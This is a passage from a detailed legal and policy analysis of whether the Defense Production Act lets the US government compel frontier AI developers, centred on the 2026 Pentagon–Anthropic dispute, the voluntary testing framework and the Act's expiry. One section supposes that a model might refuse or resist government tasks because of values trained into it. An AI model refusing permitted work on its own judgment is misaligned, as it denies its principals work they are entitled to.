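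Some conservatives and libertarians share the concern. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* argued that criminal penalties had made the voluntary framework coercive in practice. Order 14409 contains no such penalties, so they could only come from other laws, such as export laws.

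The events of June and July support Conner's description fairly well. OpenAI had a model ready, the government asked it to wait, and it released the model widely only after officials agreed. But those events came before officials had finished the framework, so they are better evidence of the administration's willingness to use pressure than of how the framework works. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, and Forlini reported no delay. No major developer is publicly known to have refused a review outright and released its model anyway, which would be the clearest test of whether participation is voluntary.

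#### What officials have answered

Trump's denial in section 3(c) of the order that he was creating a licensing system is the closest thing to an official answer. Officials have not publicly explained how that denial fits with the limits on GPT-5.6. An official told Axios that the White House was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in response to the complaint that it had consulted only the largest developers. The White House declined to comment to Axios on its decision not to publish the framework.

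Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration on August 3 to ask for information. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight of frontier AI to a civilian agency. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published the framework.

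### Later promises and requests

The administration added another voluntary measure at the end of September 2026. After a meeting with Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised to monitor what their models can do, to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, and to accept independent audits. A committee of each company's board would review the company's progress.

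Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced no means of enforcing the commitment. The companies promised to audit themselves, and Duball mentions no duty to send the audits to the government. Officials therefore learn less about developers' test results under it than under Biden's order.

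The government's requests may since have shifted from model releases to research. In early December 2026, reports emerged that the NSA had asked American AI companies to pause or narrow their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on December 8, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that the agency did not say whether it had made the request. If the reports are correct, officials have informally tried to limit a line of research, which neither Biden's reporting duty nor Trump's framework covers.

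### How the two arrangements compare

The table compares Biden's reporting duty with the framework under Order 14409, as press reports describe it.

| | Reporting duty (2023) | Voluntary framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers training or planning models above a computing threshold, and owners of very large clusters | Developers that choose to submit a closed, state-of-the-art model with national security risks |
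| What is shared | Written reports on training plans, security and the developer's own test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it |
| Can a firm refuse? | No | Yes, formally |
| What happens if it refuses? | A subpoena, then a court order; up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison for willful refusal | No penalty under the order, but officials may use other powers, as they did against Anthropic in June |

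Since the requirement was revoked in 2025, a developer that avoids dealing with the government no longer has to tell officials that it is training a powerful model. If officials hear about the model anyway and consider it dangerous, they can ask for access, but the formal rules give them no option between a request and a drastic measure such as export controls. Compulsory reports were such an option because they let the government learn about a model without interfering with its release.

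The government could use both approaches at once, as it did for several months in 2024, when BIS was collecting compulsory answers and NIST was negotiating access with Anthropic and OpenAI. BIS could use section 705 to survey just the developers that decline to join the framework.

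## Can the Act make an unwilling developer supply its model?

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without two restrictions on how the military could use them. Three days later he cut the company off instead, so no court has decided whether the Act would have allowed such an order. Whether the Act can compel a developer depends on what officials demand. Title I lets them require a developer to fill their orders first. It might let them override the developer's terms of use, but it probably does not let them make the developer train a different model.

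### The dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for military users was looser than its policy for commercial customers. It allowed military users to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude, but not to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon originally accepted those terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company the agreement worth up to $200 million.

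In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all of its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this demand a general policy. His memorandum gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services, as Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), a legal analysis published the day after Hegseth's threat.

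Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be so grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

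Hegseth did not want any supplier to have a veto over the military. A meeting in December 2025 also troubled Michael. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argued that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of a technology those operations depend on.

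Anthropic had no technical means of exercising such control. It cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude and cannot change or shut down a model the Pentagon has deployed. The restrictions were promises in a contract, but they could still affect an operation because officers who wanted to honor the contract would have to stop and ask.

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. On February 26, Amodei publicly replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon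 the access it wanted.

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation a little over an hour later. Neither man used the Act. But Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time.

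The Pentagon relied on two statutes for the designation, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On August 27, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will grant it. Neither case addressed whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude.

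### The powers in Title I

The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* sets out three powers: priority, compelled acceptance and allocation.

#### Priority

The priority power, which puts defense orders ahead of a company's other work, does not cover employment contracts, so officials could not use it to order a developer's engineers to stay in their jobs.

The Pentagon gives priority ratings to about 300,000 contracts a year, according to Baker's *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Most have a "DO" rating, which puts them ahead of ordinary commercial orders. A few especially urgent ones have a "DX" rating, which puts them ahead of DO orders as well. A rated order must include a specific delivery date and a statement that the supplier is required to follow the government's priority rules.

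#### Compelled acceptance

Title I lets the president require "any person he finds to be capable" of performing an order to accept it. Otherwise, a company could avoid the priority rules by turning down the order.

Baker points out that this may not cover new contracts. The president can set priorities for performance "under contracts or orders", and the word "under" could mean that a contract must already exist. On that reading, a developer that had never worked for the government could refuse its first order. But Congress also wrote that the president may require "acceptance" of these orders, and a company doesn't need to accept a contract it has already signed. BIS takes the broader view in its regulations, which require companies to accept every rated order unless an exception applies.

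The exceptions are in section 700.13 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) lists five cases in which a supplier may refuse:

- The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item that the supplier does not supply or a service that it does not perform.
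- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This does not apply when the buyer is the US government.
- Accepting the order would violate another order or rule that the Commerce Department has issued under the Act or related laws.

The first two are the most useful to an AI developer that objects to the government's terms. Rozenshtein quotes both as current law in 2026. The third might protect a model that a developer has used only for its own research and never sold.

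All five exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The Pentagon can rate its own orders, but it would need the Commerce Department to remove the exceptions. That would not be much of an obstacle if the president wanted the order to succeed. But removing them would leave the government relying on the statute alone, and Commerce cannot give itself more power than Congress granted.

A supplier also may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated order, or impose different terms. If it cannot deliver on time, it must reject the requested date and offer the earliest one it can meet. Under the 2019 rules, it has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, and must give written reasons for a refusal. In a disaster, the government can demand an answer in as little as six hours.

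#### Allocation

The allocation power lets the president control how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. He can do this "upon such conditions" and as extensively as he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Congress added services in 1991. Without that change, a developer that sells access to a model over the internet might argue that it provides neither a material nor a facility.

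During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide aluminum, copper and other scarce metals between military and civilian factories. Baker found almost no use of allocation since then, apart from a standing arrangement for civilian aircraft to support the military. Rozenshtein, however, counts the redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic as a use of Title I's broader powers. Either way, past use gives little indication of how far a president can go in setting "conditions". Baker calls the wording "broad, if not breathtaking" and suggests that its breadth may make presidents reluctant to use the power.

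Congress barred the president from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without making two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. President Trump made these findings for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020.

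The Pentagon probably would not have needed the findings to get Claude for itself, because ordering Anthropic to supply one customer does not control a whole market. It would be much more likely to need them if it told Anthropic which civilian customers could use Claude. Even then, the government could argue that the requirement for findings covers only a "material" and that access to a model is a service.

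BIS has set stricter limits on its own use of allocation. According to the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), BIS will allocate only if rated orders cannot secure enough supply, or if using them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, allocation orders must treat suppliers equitably and must not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. The Commerce Department must also prepare a plan that includes the written national defense determination that President Obama's 2012 order requires.

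These rules would have made it hard for the Commerce Department to single out Anthropic. President Trump might have avoided them by issuing an allocation order himself, because Congress gave the allocation power to the president and the rules describe how the department will use it. Baker notes that a president's direction takes legal precedence over an agency's.

#### Penalties

Willfully disobeying a Title I order carries the same maximum penalties as willfully refusing a demand under section 705: a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Here too, a frontier developer has more to fear from prison and court orders than from the fine.

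Companies have rarely fought the government over Title I in court. Most of the leading cases on the Act date from the 1950s, according to Baker. He expected any attempt to use the Act in new ways on AI companies to lead to litigation. He predicted that companies would dispute the connection to national defense, accuse officials of breaking the Act's rules, and rely on the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments. They might even argue that the allocation power has lapsed through disuse, though American courts seldom accept such arguments.

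### Faster access to the same model

The government could most easily defend an order for the same model that other customers buy, on the same terms, but sooner. Suppose a developer's servers can process at most 100 million requests an hour, and it has promised all of that capacity to its customers. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for 5 million requests an hour, the developer would have to delay or drop 5 million of its customers' requests each hour.

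Rozenshtein considers this power well established, and the government already uses it to buy software and computing services. A developer could not refuse on the grounds that its capacity was committed to orders without a priority rating under the Act. It would also face little risk of having to compensate the customers it let down, because section 707 protects a company from damages for obeying an order under the Act.

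A developer that had never sold to the government could use Baker's narrow reading to argue that Title I does not cover a first contract. It would probably lose, because the statute uses the word "acceptance" and the BIS regulations impose a clear duty to accept.

The developer would have a stronger objection if the government wanted a copy of the model's weights to run on its own machines. A company that sells only online access could argue that the weights are an item "not supplied". Anthropic could not easily have argued this, because it already provided models for use on Pentagon systems.

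But faster access would not have settled the dispute, because the Pentagon already had Claude. A rated order entitles the government to terms as good as those for comparable unrated orders, and the usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than the one for commercial customers. A priority rating alone would therefore not have changed the product Hegseth was complaining about.

### The same model without the restrictions

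Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon most likely wanted Claude without the two contractual limits, and that whether the Act could require this is a much harder legal question. The two sides would disagree about whether Claude without those limits is the same product.

The government would argue that dropping the limits would change only the contract. Claude would have the same weights and abilities, and Anthropic would not have to write any code. The facts in Judge Lin's order support this argument, because they show that Anthropic's policy had no technical effect on the models it had already delivered. An order to drop the limits would have given the Pentagon legal permission to use a model it already possessed.

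Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it does not offer Claude to anyone for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. On that view, the order would be for a service "not performed". The company could also rely on the exception for buyers that refuse its regularly established terms, since every version of the Pentagon's usage policy had included the restrictions before this dispute.

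Anthropic's reading also fits the structure of the priority power. Congress let the president require companies to accept orders "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and priority concerns whose order a company fills first. An order that requires a supplier to abandon its terms has a different purpose. If the government could rewrite any contract simply by giving it a priority rating, the regulations' protection of a supplier's established terms would serve little purpose.

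The government has a better chance with allocation, because Congress expressly allowed the president to set conditions on it. The government could argue that one such condition is permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would answer that these conditions are for dividing up scarce resources. Baker's examples of how the government might use Title I for AI are computer chips and cloud computing, which can run short, whereas a developer can copy a trained model for one customer without taking it from another.

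Hegseth weakened the case for a shortage on February 24, when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers without such concerns. If one of them could do the work, the Commerce Department would struggle to show under its rules that supply was insufficient. The Pentagon might reply that Claude was better than the alternatives, but it would then have to explain why agencies could do without Claude on February 27.

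Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI for the Institute for Law & AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the question is contested but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. The government's case would be strongest if the president issued the order himself. If the Commerce Department had to follow its existing rules, it would need to identify a shortage and treat suppliers equitably, so Anthropic would probably have the better case.

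Even a successful order might leave disputes over liability and price. According to Baker, Section 707 does not clearly protect a company from lawsuits over injuries, so people harmed by a use the developer had warned against could sue it. Baker also writes that nothing in the Act requires a company to accept less than fair market value, but a use that a developer has never sold has no market price.

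### A retrained model

Even without contractual limits or legal objections from Anthropic, a model might refuse or resist some tasks because the company trains its models to follow certain values. The government could then want Anthropic to train those tendencies out.

That looks much more like an order for a new product. Facts that both sides accepted in the California case further strengthen Anthropic's position. Judge Lin explains that the company cannot update a Claude model as it would ordinary software, but has to train a new model to replace the old one.

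Baker describes a long-standing disagreement over whether Title I can require a company to make something it does not ordinarily make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have suggested on their websites that it can. During the pandemic, officials seem to have settled the question case by case. General Motors and Ford, for instance, made ventilators in partnership with companies that already knew how to make them. Baker thinks that if Congress wants the Act to reach such products, that "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine would give a court more reason for doubt.

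The government would have two replies. First, the Act defines services to include the "development" of a critical technology item, which could describe retraining. Second, officials could argue that adapting models for the government is a service Anthropic already performs. The company makes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

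This second reply is good but probably not enough. A company that agrees to customize its product for some purposes has not offered to customize it for every purpose. Rozenshtein also expects the government to have more trouble with retraining than with contractual limits, and a court would probably rule against the government unless Congress had given it clearer authority.

#### The comparison with Apple

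In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock iPhones, including by writing special software. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders needed to support their other powers. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help because the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer", as Rozenshtein recounts. The FBI dropped its best-known demand, over a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, after it found another way to unlock the phone, and no appeals court decided whether the All Writs Act allows such orders.

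The Defense Production Act would give the government a firmer legal basis against an AI developer than the All Writs Act would. The All Writs Act fills gaps in court procedure and does not mention making companies produce anything. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to compel companies, so a judge could not reject a Title I order solely on the ground that Congress had never given the president such a power.

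Apple objected that the FBI wanted it to create a tool that defeated its own security features, and Anthropic could still make a similar objection to an order to remove its model's safeguards. A court might want very clear authority before making a company undermine its own product's design. Baker suggested in 2021 that the Apple litigation might serve as both "the model and the deterrent" for disputes under the Act. He warned that such a fight could expose a company's trade secrets.

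#### Training as speech

Forcing a developer to retrain its model would raise a First Amendment question that the courts have not settled. During training, the developer decides which requests the model should refuse and what values its answers should reflect. If those are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, an order to reverse them might compel the developer to express values it rejects.

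In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions about what an algorithm displays are protected expression. But several justices doubted how far that principle should go, and the case concerned social media feeds that millions of people see. A retrained Claude in a classified military system would have no public audience. Few people would see its outputs as Anthropic's opinions, and a court might decide that the order regulates what a product does rather than speech.

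The argument is even weaker against an order that only removes contractual limits. Anthropic would not have to change anything Claude expresses, and it could still criticize autonomous weapons in public. It would lose the right to forbid a use, which courts would more naturally treat as a matter of contract or property.

A developer might do better with a claim of retaliation. Judge Lin found that the government blacklisted Anthropic to punish it publicly for its criticism. If officials used the Act against a developer for the same reason, the developer could make the same claim, whether or not its model's outputs counted as speech. However, the D.C. Circuit panel found no constitutional violation in the parallel case, so the outcome might depend on which court heard the claim.

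### Can a supplier be both a risk and essential?

Hegseth threatened on the same day to treat Anthropic both as a danger to military systems and as a company the military could not do without. Rozenshtein found the two positions difficult to reconcile. Judge Lin went further and treated the threat to use the Act as evidence against a genuine fear of sabotage. She reasoned that an order under the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security.

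Hegseth presented the two measures as alternatives, which weakens the contradiction. Thayer's argument also offers a way to combine them. A supplier might be risky because it is essential, since the more the military depends on a product, the more harm the supplier can do by withholding it.

This explains why the Pentagon might have wanted control over Claude, or a second supplier, much better than it explains the designation. The statute at issue in California defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which is different from open disagreement over contract terms. And on March 4, the morning after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

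The six-month transition made the government's position harder to defend. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was barring other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it. The judges still upheld the designation because they thought weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

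The designation could also hinder a later attempt to use the Act against Anthropic. Any Title I order has to promote the national defense, and the best evidence against such an order would come from the government itself, because the president wrote of the company's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it." A court might still accept that needs had changed, especially since agencies began working with Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

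### How an unused power can still work

A developer that thinks an order is unlawful may still obey it, because its executives could face prosecution if it refuses and later loses in court. Bullock therefore expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

Even a few days of compliance can do lasting harm when a company objects to how the government uses its product. A manufacturer that fills an unlawful order for steel can be paid for the steel, but if the Pentagon used Claude to search through Americans' data before a judge intervened, paying Anthropic would not undo the search. Such a developer has a good reason to seek a compromise before the order arrives.

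Baker described the same effect five years before the dispute. He wrote that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" for the government to get what it wants by consulting a company. His example was the Biden administration's vaccine program. Officials steered supplies where they wanted them by giving priority to contracts for the materials that vaccine makers needed, without formally using the allocation power. Uncertainty about that power may have helped, because neither side could be sure what would happen if the president used it.

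Rozenshtein applied Baker's point to Anthropic and argued that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change the company's behavior, not a win in court. Other leading developers had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had agreed for classified work as well, so Anthropic was negotiating alone.

Amodei refused two days after the threat, even though Anthropic also faced a blacklisting that it later told the D.C. Circuit could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts. It is hard to know whether the threat made other developers more accommodating, since their agreements came first and companies rarely explain such decisions.

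In Baker's example, vaccine makers wanted to make vaccines, and the government mostly had to persuade them about timing, materials and money. He called this a "friendly" use of the Act, in which officials and industry worked out together what was needed. Anthropic, by contrast, objected to the purpose itself, so the two sides had less to trade. The threat of compulsion probably works best on a developer that is willing to supply its model but wants better terms or more time, and worst on one that would rather lose the government's business than allow a particular use.

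## How dependable is a power that keeps expiring?

Most of the Defense Production Act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. Congress has always renewed the Act eventually, so officials who want a single survey or order can usually count on it. A quarterly reporting requirement is more vulnerable to a lapse, because the Act has to be in force on every reporting date.

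### What expires and what survives

The Act's expiration clause, or sunset, is section 717. It applies to all three remaining titles except for four sections, which the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists by their numbers in the U.S. Code:

- 50 U.S.C. 4514 (section 104) mainly bars wage and price controls that Congress has not authorized.
- 50 U.S.C. 4557 (section 707) protects a company from damages for obeying an order under the Act.
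- 50 U.S.C. 4558 (section 708) covers voluntary agreements between companies.
- 50 U.S.C. 4565 (section 721) lets the president review and block certain foreign investments in American companies.

The provisions that survive a lapse in the Act cannot make a developer answer the government's questions or fill its orders. The power to demand information under section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) and the priority and allocation powers in section 101 (50 U.S.C. 4511) expire, along with the criminal penalties that back them.

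### What a lapse would do to a reporting duty

If BIS had finished its rule on quarterly AI reports and President Trump had left it in place, developers would have owed a notice on October 15, 2025, two weeks after the Act lapsed.

A developer could have argued that it had no obligations that day, because a regulation has no force without a statute authorizing it. The government could have replied that section 705 entitles the president to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But section 717 ends section 705 and makes no exception for those two years. A court might reconcile the two sections by letting officials investigate what companies did before the lapse, such as whether they obeyed a rated order, but not demand new reports on future training runs. No court appears to have decided the question.

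The law is clearer for a report that was due before the lapse. Under a general federal statute, 1 U.S.C. 109, a penalty already incurred survives the end of a temporary law unless that law says otherwise. A developer that willfully ignored a July deadline could therefore still have faced prosecution in October.

Congress renewed the Act in November 2025, so the January 2026 notice would probably have been due as usual. Congress can make a renewal retroactive, but the Constitution bars it from making past conduct a crime. So a developer that skipped the October notice would have had a strong defense against prosecution if a court found that the duty had lapsed.

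The government would have lost little information in those six weeks. Each notice had to cover the next six months, so the July notice would have described training planned through mid-January. A lapse as long as the one in 1990 and 1991 would have spanned three quarterly deadlines, and officials might have missed whole training runs.

During a lapse, the president cannot use Title I of the Act to make a company accept a new order. Section 717 preserves contracts the government has already made, so a company would still have to do that work. But the company could dispute whether the work still had priority over other customers' orders.

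The military has some alternatives when the Act lapses. During the 1990 lapse, which spanned the Gulf War, the government relied on other laws, including a provision of the Selective Service Act that lets the president order articles and materials for the armed forces. A developer that sells online access to a model could argue that it supplies neither.

### How often Congress has renewed the Act

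According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has reauthorized parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every 17 months. In the past 40 years it has let the Act lapse at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

Laws passed in 2014 and 2018 extended the Act for five and six years, but since it lapsed in 2025, Congress has renewed it for only months at a time.

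| Law | Enacted | New expiration date |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 defense authorization | August 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| Stopgap funding law | November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| 2026 defense authorization | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The latest extension is one sentence in a long funding law, between provisions on food aid and chemical safety fees. It replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" and changes nothing else in the Act (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate had passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. Those margins are weak evidence of support for the Act,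 because lawmakers were voting to keep the government funded.

Congress has most often renewed the Act through a standalone bill. Since 2018 it has instead used defense and funding bills, so an unrelated dispute can cause the Act to lapse. The 2025 lapse coincided with a government shutdown.

A typical BIS survey takes longer than any extension since the lapse. BIS began sending out its additive manufacturing survey on November 16, 2026, only 25 days before its power to require answers was due to expire.

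A long lapse still seems unlikely, because the Pentagon depends heavily on the Act. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 included about $30.4 billion for work under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is more than twice the total Congress has appropriated for such work since fiscal year 2020, which is at least $13.1 billion.

So far, a change of president has done more to end AI reporting than the Act's expiration has. Trump revoked Biden's AI order more than eight months before the Act lapsed.

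#### The next extension

One way Congress could renew the Act for longer is through the 2027 defense authorization bill. In June 2026, Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding a full rewrite of the Act to the bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its version of the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. It is unclear whether that version includes Davidson's text.

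Banks, utilities and other industries had the same idea in early November, when they asked Congress to use the defense bill to renew a cybersecurity law that also expires on December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Congress does not appear to have passed another extension of the Defense Production Act by early December.

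### What H.R. 7688 would change

Davidson's rewrite began as a separate bill, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. He introduced it with two Republicans and two Democrats on February 25, 2026, the day after Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a bill this long takes more than a day to write.

The House Financial Services Committee replaced the original text of H.R. 7688 and approved the bill 41 to 0 on April 15. By August 13, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

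The table shows the changes that matter most to an AI developer, based on the committee's text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

| | Current Act | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset | December 11, 2026 | 2031 |
| Title I orders | "Necessary or appropriate" for national defense | "Necessary" for national defense |
| Control of a civilian market | Two findings about scarcity and hardship | The same findings, a declared emergency or disaster, and a time limit |
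| Section 705 demands | "Necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" | "Necessary" |
| Maximum fine for refusing | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal data | No specific ban | Officials may not demand it under section 705 |
| Lawsuits against the government | Usually start in a federal district court | Only in the D.C. Circuit |

As currently worded, the bill would move the sunset to December 11, 2031. The intended date was September 30, 2031, but the bill changes only the year, and Congress has since changed the day and month. Either date would give BIS time to run several surveys of AI developers, or to keep a quarterly reporting rule in place, without depending on the next funding bill.

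#### Would it have blocked the 2023 reporting duty?

H.R. 7688 would probably not have blocked most of the reporting duty, because it would not require an emergency before officials use section 705. But it would have made some of the questions harder to defend.

The bill would remove the words "in his discretion", one of the government's main supports in court. It would also limit industry studies to information that is "essential" to them. BIS could still have argued that it cannot study the AI industry without knowing where the largest computing clusters are and how developers protect their models. It would have had more trouble showing that it needs test results on biological weapons for such a study.

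The January 2024 survey would therefore have had a better chance than the quarterly rule. BIS could hardly have shown in advance that the answers to the rule's open-ended questions were essential.

The ban on sensitive personal data covers information that could cause a person substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness if it leaked. It would have had little effect on the reports, because they concerned models and machines. BIS might have been unable to ask for details of employees' background checks, but it could still have asked how many employees had access to a model's weights.

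Unlike the present fine, the higher one would probably have exceeded what a company would spend on a year of quarterly reports, but a frontier developer could still easily have afforded it. The bill would also raise the maximum fine to $100,000 for officials who leak confidential answers.

#### Would it have blocked the 2026 threat?

The answer depends partly on how broadly the bill's emergency condition applies. The Congressional Research Service reads it as covering Title I in general, which would limit the president to using those powers for a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. On that reading, Hegseth would have needed a declared emergency to force Anthropic to supply Claude.

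The wording of the bill supports a narrower reading. The committee put the condition in section 101(b), which restricts only control of the civilian market, so the condition would not cover an order for one company to serve the Pentagon. The broader reading would also require the findings already in section 101(b) to apply to every use of Title I, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's hundreds of thousands of routine priority ratings.

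Even the broader reading would be a weak barrier, because the president can declare a national emergency himself. Presidents have kept dozens of emergencies in force at once, including one over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. The government would still have had to show that an order for Claude addressed the emergency it cited.

Anthropic would have gained more from the removal of "or appropriate", because Hegseth's remark about having many other suppliers makes it hard to call an order for Claude necessary. But the bill would leave that judgment to the president, and courts are often reluctant to second-guess a president on national defense.

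Other changes would have helped the government. The bill would let agency heads with delegated Title I powers waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. It defines critical technologies as the Act's foreign investment rules do, and that definition includes many technologies under export control. An AI model under such controls might qualify, and officials could then try to waive the regulation that protects a supplier's usual terms.

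Anthropic would also have had to sue in the D.C. Circuit, where it has so far done worse than in the California district court. It could still have asked the appeals court to block an order quickly, but it would have lost its choice of court and the benefit of a trial judge's findings of fact.

The bill restricts where a company can sue, but it does not clearly stop a company from defending itself in district court when the government tries to enforce a subpoena. A developer that preferred its local court might therefore refuse a demand for information and wait for the government to try to enforce it.

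#### Would it settle whether the Act covers AI?

H.R. 7688's changes to Title I and section 705 do not mention AI, so they would neither confirm nor forbid what Biden did or Hegseth threatened. The bill also would not add AI to the definition of national defense.

The bill lists AI as one of six fields for a new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology, alongside biotechnology, cryptography and quantum computing, materials science, semiconductors and space. The subcommittee would be part of the committee of officials that coordinates use of the Act, and would study how such technologies affect activities essential to national defense and how agencies and companies could use them. It would not regulate developers, but a president could cite its findings as evidence that AI matters to national defense.

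Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the Act's definitions. Members have proposed similar changes for other subjects, including a Senate bill, S. 3600, that would add housing to the definition of national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service. None of the bills the Service cited as examples in February 2026 concerned AI.

If Congress keeps renewing the Act without mentioning AI, the government may argue that lawmakers knew about the 2023 order and accepted it. Courts sometimes infer approval when Congress reenacts a law that officials have long read in a particular way. The September 2026 extension is poor evidence of approval, because Congress only changed a date, and did so after Trump had revoked the order.

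## Does compulsion reach the developers that contracts miss?

Officials can use the Act on an American developer that refuses all federal contracts, but mainly to get information. They can question the company under section 705, and under Title I they can probably require it to supply a product it already sells. Neither provision clearly lets them delay a model they consider dangerous. The Act is even weaker against a foreign developer that keeps its staff, servers and records abroad.

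### What the government can get from four developers

The table compares a developer that sells to the Pentagon, an American firm that refuses all federal work, an American firm that releases open weights, and a foreign firm with American customers. Each cell shows whether contracts, section 705 or Title I is the most useful power.

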